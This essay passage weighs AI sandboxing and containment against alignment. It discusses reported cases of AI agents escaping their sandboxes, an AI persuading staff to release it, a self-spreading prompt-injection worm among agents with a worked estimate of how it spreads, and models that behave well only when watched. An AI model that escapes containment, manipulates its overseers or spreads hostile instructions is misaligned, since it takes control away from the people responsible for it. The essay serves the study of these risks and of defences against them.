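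Leaving holes open for the sake of the warnings would be a mistake, because a company can get the same warning from a blocked attempt if it records the attempt and tells people about it. OpenAI treated its September escape as more than a security fault, and also decided to retrain the model to remove the tendency to misbehave. But deepy is right that repairing a sandbox closes one way out and is no evidence that the model would no longer try to escape.

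The usual remedy for false confidence is to specify exactly what each barrier should stop. *The Sandboxing Manifesto* says the word "sandbox" has been "diluted until it guarantees nothing", because people apply it to everything from browser tabs to a file of rules kept beside the agent. It proposes treating a sandbox as a falsifiable claim. Users would then have to trust a written specification instead of the agent.

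A claim of this kind might read, "A program with full control of this container cannot open a connection to any address outside the approved list." Before each test, an engineer could run a short program that tries to open one. If it succeeded, the claim would be false and the test would not go ahead. The engineer should also list what the claim does not cover, such as covert channels, misuse of approved addresses, and persuasion of staff.

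CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, gives an example of what such a list can reveal. An agent was allowed to contact a gym's booking service, but no rule limited whose reservation it could act on, and a sandbox does not control that.

OpenAI's September escape showed that precise claims don't prevent failure. But the company's safety case had stated that the model could not reach the live internet, so the agent's first contact with a chatbot plainly contradicted it, and monitors were looking for that kind of contact. Anthropic's staff held a similar belief but had nothing in place to detect that it was wrong.

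### The case for putting containment first

Some writers argue that containment should be the first priority, mainly because any amount of it is useful, while alignment has to be almost perfect to be safe. A mostly aligned system might still cause a catastrophe through the part of its behaviour that isn't aligned, whereas a box that works for only five years still gives people that time. These writers add that engineers know what they are trying to build when they isolate a computer, but alignment researchers still disagree about what success would look like and may need decades to reach it.

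These writers expect the objection that a superintelligence would talk its way out. They would train staff to recognise manipulation, rotate them to limit their time with the AI, and screen out people who are easy to influence. The AI would give dry answers and could not discuss certain subjects. Most importantly, the people who talk to it would have no way to release it. The writers accept that companies won't choose such limits voluntarily and want governments to impose them, as they do for nuclear power plants. They think a well-contained and partly aligned AI could still be revolutionary as an adviser.

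The plan for the staff is sensible, and the experiments on persuasion give some support for keeping the people who talk to an AI from having the power to release it. But the plan suits a single AI in a guarded room. One designer of an older, multilevel containment box says most of his ideas probably won't work now that companies run many copies of a model at once and anyone can download other models. He still sees some promise in hidden stop signals, which are secret words or puzzles that would halt an AI that came across them.

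The contrast between partial alignment and partial containment is also oversimplified. Partial alignment already prevents a good deal of harm. In prompt injection tests that Anthropic commissioned, its latest models resisted nearly every attack even without permission checks. Partial containment can also fail badly, as it did in July through OpenAI's shared package service. The value of either approach depends on whether the remaining failures are small and reversible, and whether anyone notices them in time.

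The argument is strongest as a claim about what must come first. A developer needs a secure environment before training or testing a dangerous model, just as a laboratory needs a sealed room before handling a dangerous virus. That doesn't mean containment should get most of the research budget, or that it can replace research on making the models themselves safe.

### Green's assessment of sandboxing

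Green has less at stake in the question than most. He says he tries hard not to work on AI and mostly wants to referee other people's arguments. He is harsh about OpenAI's response to the incident and thinks there may be many more cases than the known ones, since outside investigators keep finding traces of agents on public websites.

Green's most original argument is that a worm could spread between personal agents while each stays in its sandbox. It would need only a message that agents will obey and pass on. OpenAI's alignment team has shown that models can spread a self-replicating prompt injection, though Green had not seen one outside the laboratory.

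Such a worm can keep spreading only if each hijacked agent hijacks more than one other on average. As a rough example, if each hijacked agent sends the message to 50 others and 1% obey, each produces half a new case on average, and the outbreak dies out after about two agents in total. If 3% obey, each produces 1.5 new cases, and the tenth round alone adds about 58.

Engineers could stop this second outbreak by limiting each agent to 20 contacts, which would lower the figure to 0.6. Better training could also stop it, by returning the share that obey to 1%. Containment sets the number of contacts, alignment largely sets the share that obey, and the size of the outbreak depends on their product. A small improvement in both could therefore achieve what would take a large improvement in either one alone.

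The comparison with July is limited because OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate and they were all working on the same test, which gave them unusual reasons to take one another's advice. Agents that serve different people might ignore one another's instructions. But Green's argument does show that a company can't establish the safety of a thousand agents by testing one sandbox a thousand times. Someone has to test the agents together, with the shared services they will use once deployed.

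### The disagreements that remain

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are making different claims. Cotra argues against relying on sandboxes alone, which few practitioners recommend. Lee and Antani describe failures that have already happened and say little about how to contain a superintelligence. It could be true both that OpenAI neglected basic security and that its agents had alarming motives.

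The sharpest remaining dispute is over whether defenses can keep up with AI's abilities. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can, if companies and governments invest in it, but Cotra doubts that hardening can by itself. A standard test would help to settle this. Each time a developer finished a new model, outside testers would give it the same computing budget to attack the best sandbox then available. Cotra would have reason to worry less if the sandboxes held for several generations of models, while Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism would be hard to maintain if each new model broke the latest sandbox within weeks. Cotra's forecast of hidden deployments will provide an earlier, rougher check in early 2027, though people might miss a hidden deployment.

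Practitioners and AI researchers also disagree about how much is left to discover. If an agent broke out of a laboratory that independent auditors had just found to be following standard practice, that would be evidence against the practitioners' view, especially if the agent got past several separate layers of containment. A long period without reported breakouts after companies adopted standard practice would support their view, but only if there were also full figures on the number of tests and blocked attempts, since otherwise nobody may have been looking for breakouts.

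The choice between containment and alignment depends partly on whether training can remove models' tendency to try to escape. Researchers could test this by giving models impossible tasks in an environment with an apparent way out and no visible monitoring. If newer models reliably reported that they were stuck, there would be a stronger case for putting more money into alignment. If they behaved well only when they could tell that someone was watching, companies would need strong barriers for much longer and would have reason to doubt the good behaviour they saw in other tests.

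No available observation would settle the argument about superintelligence. Yudkowsky can accept that a sandbox has contained every model so far and still expect it to fail against a much more capable one, and nobody can safely test that in advance. His opponents could weaken his case by building a small, formally verified barrier that withstood years of attack by the best available AI, though he could still reply that the barrier wouldn't protect the people who have to read the AI's output.
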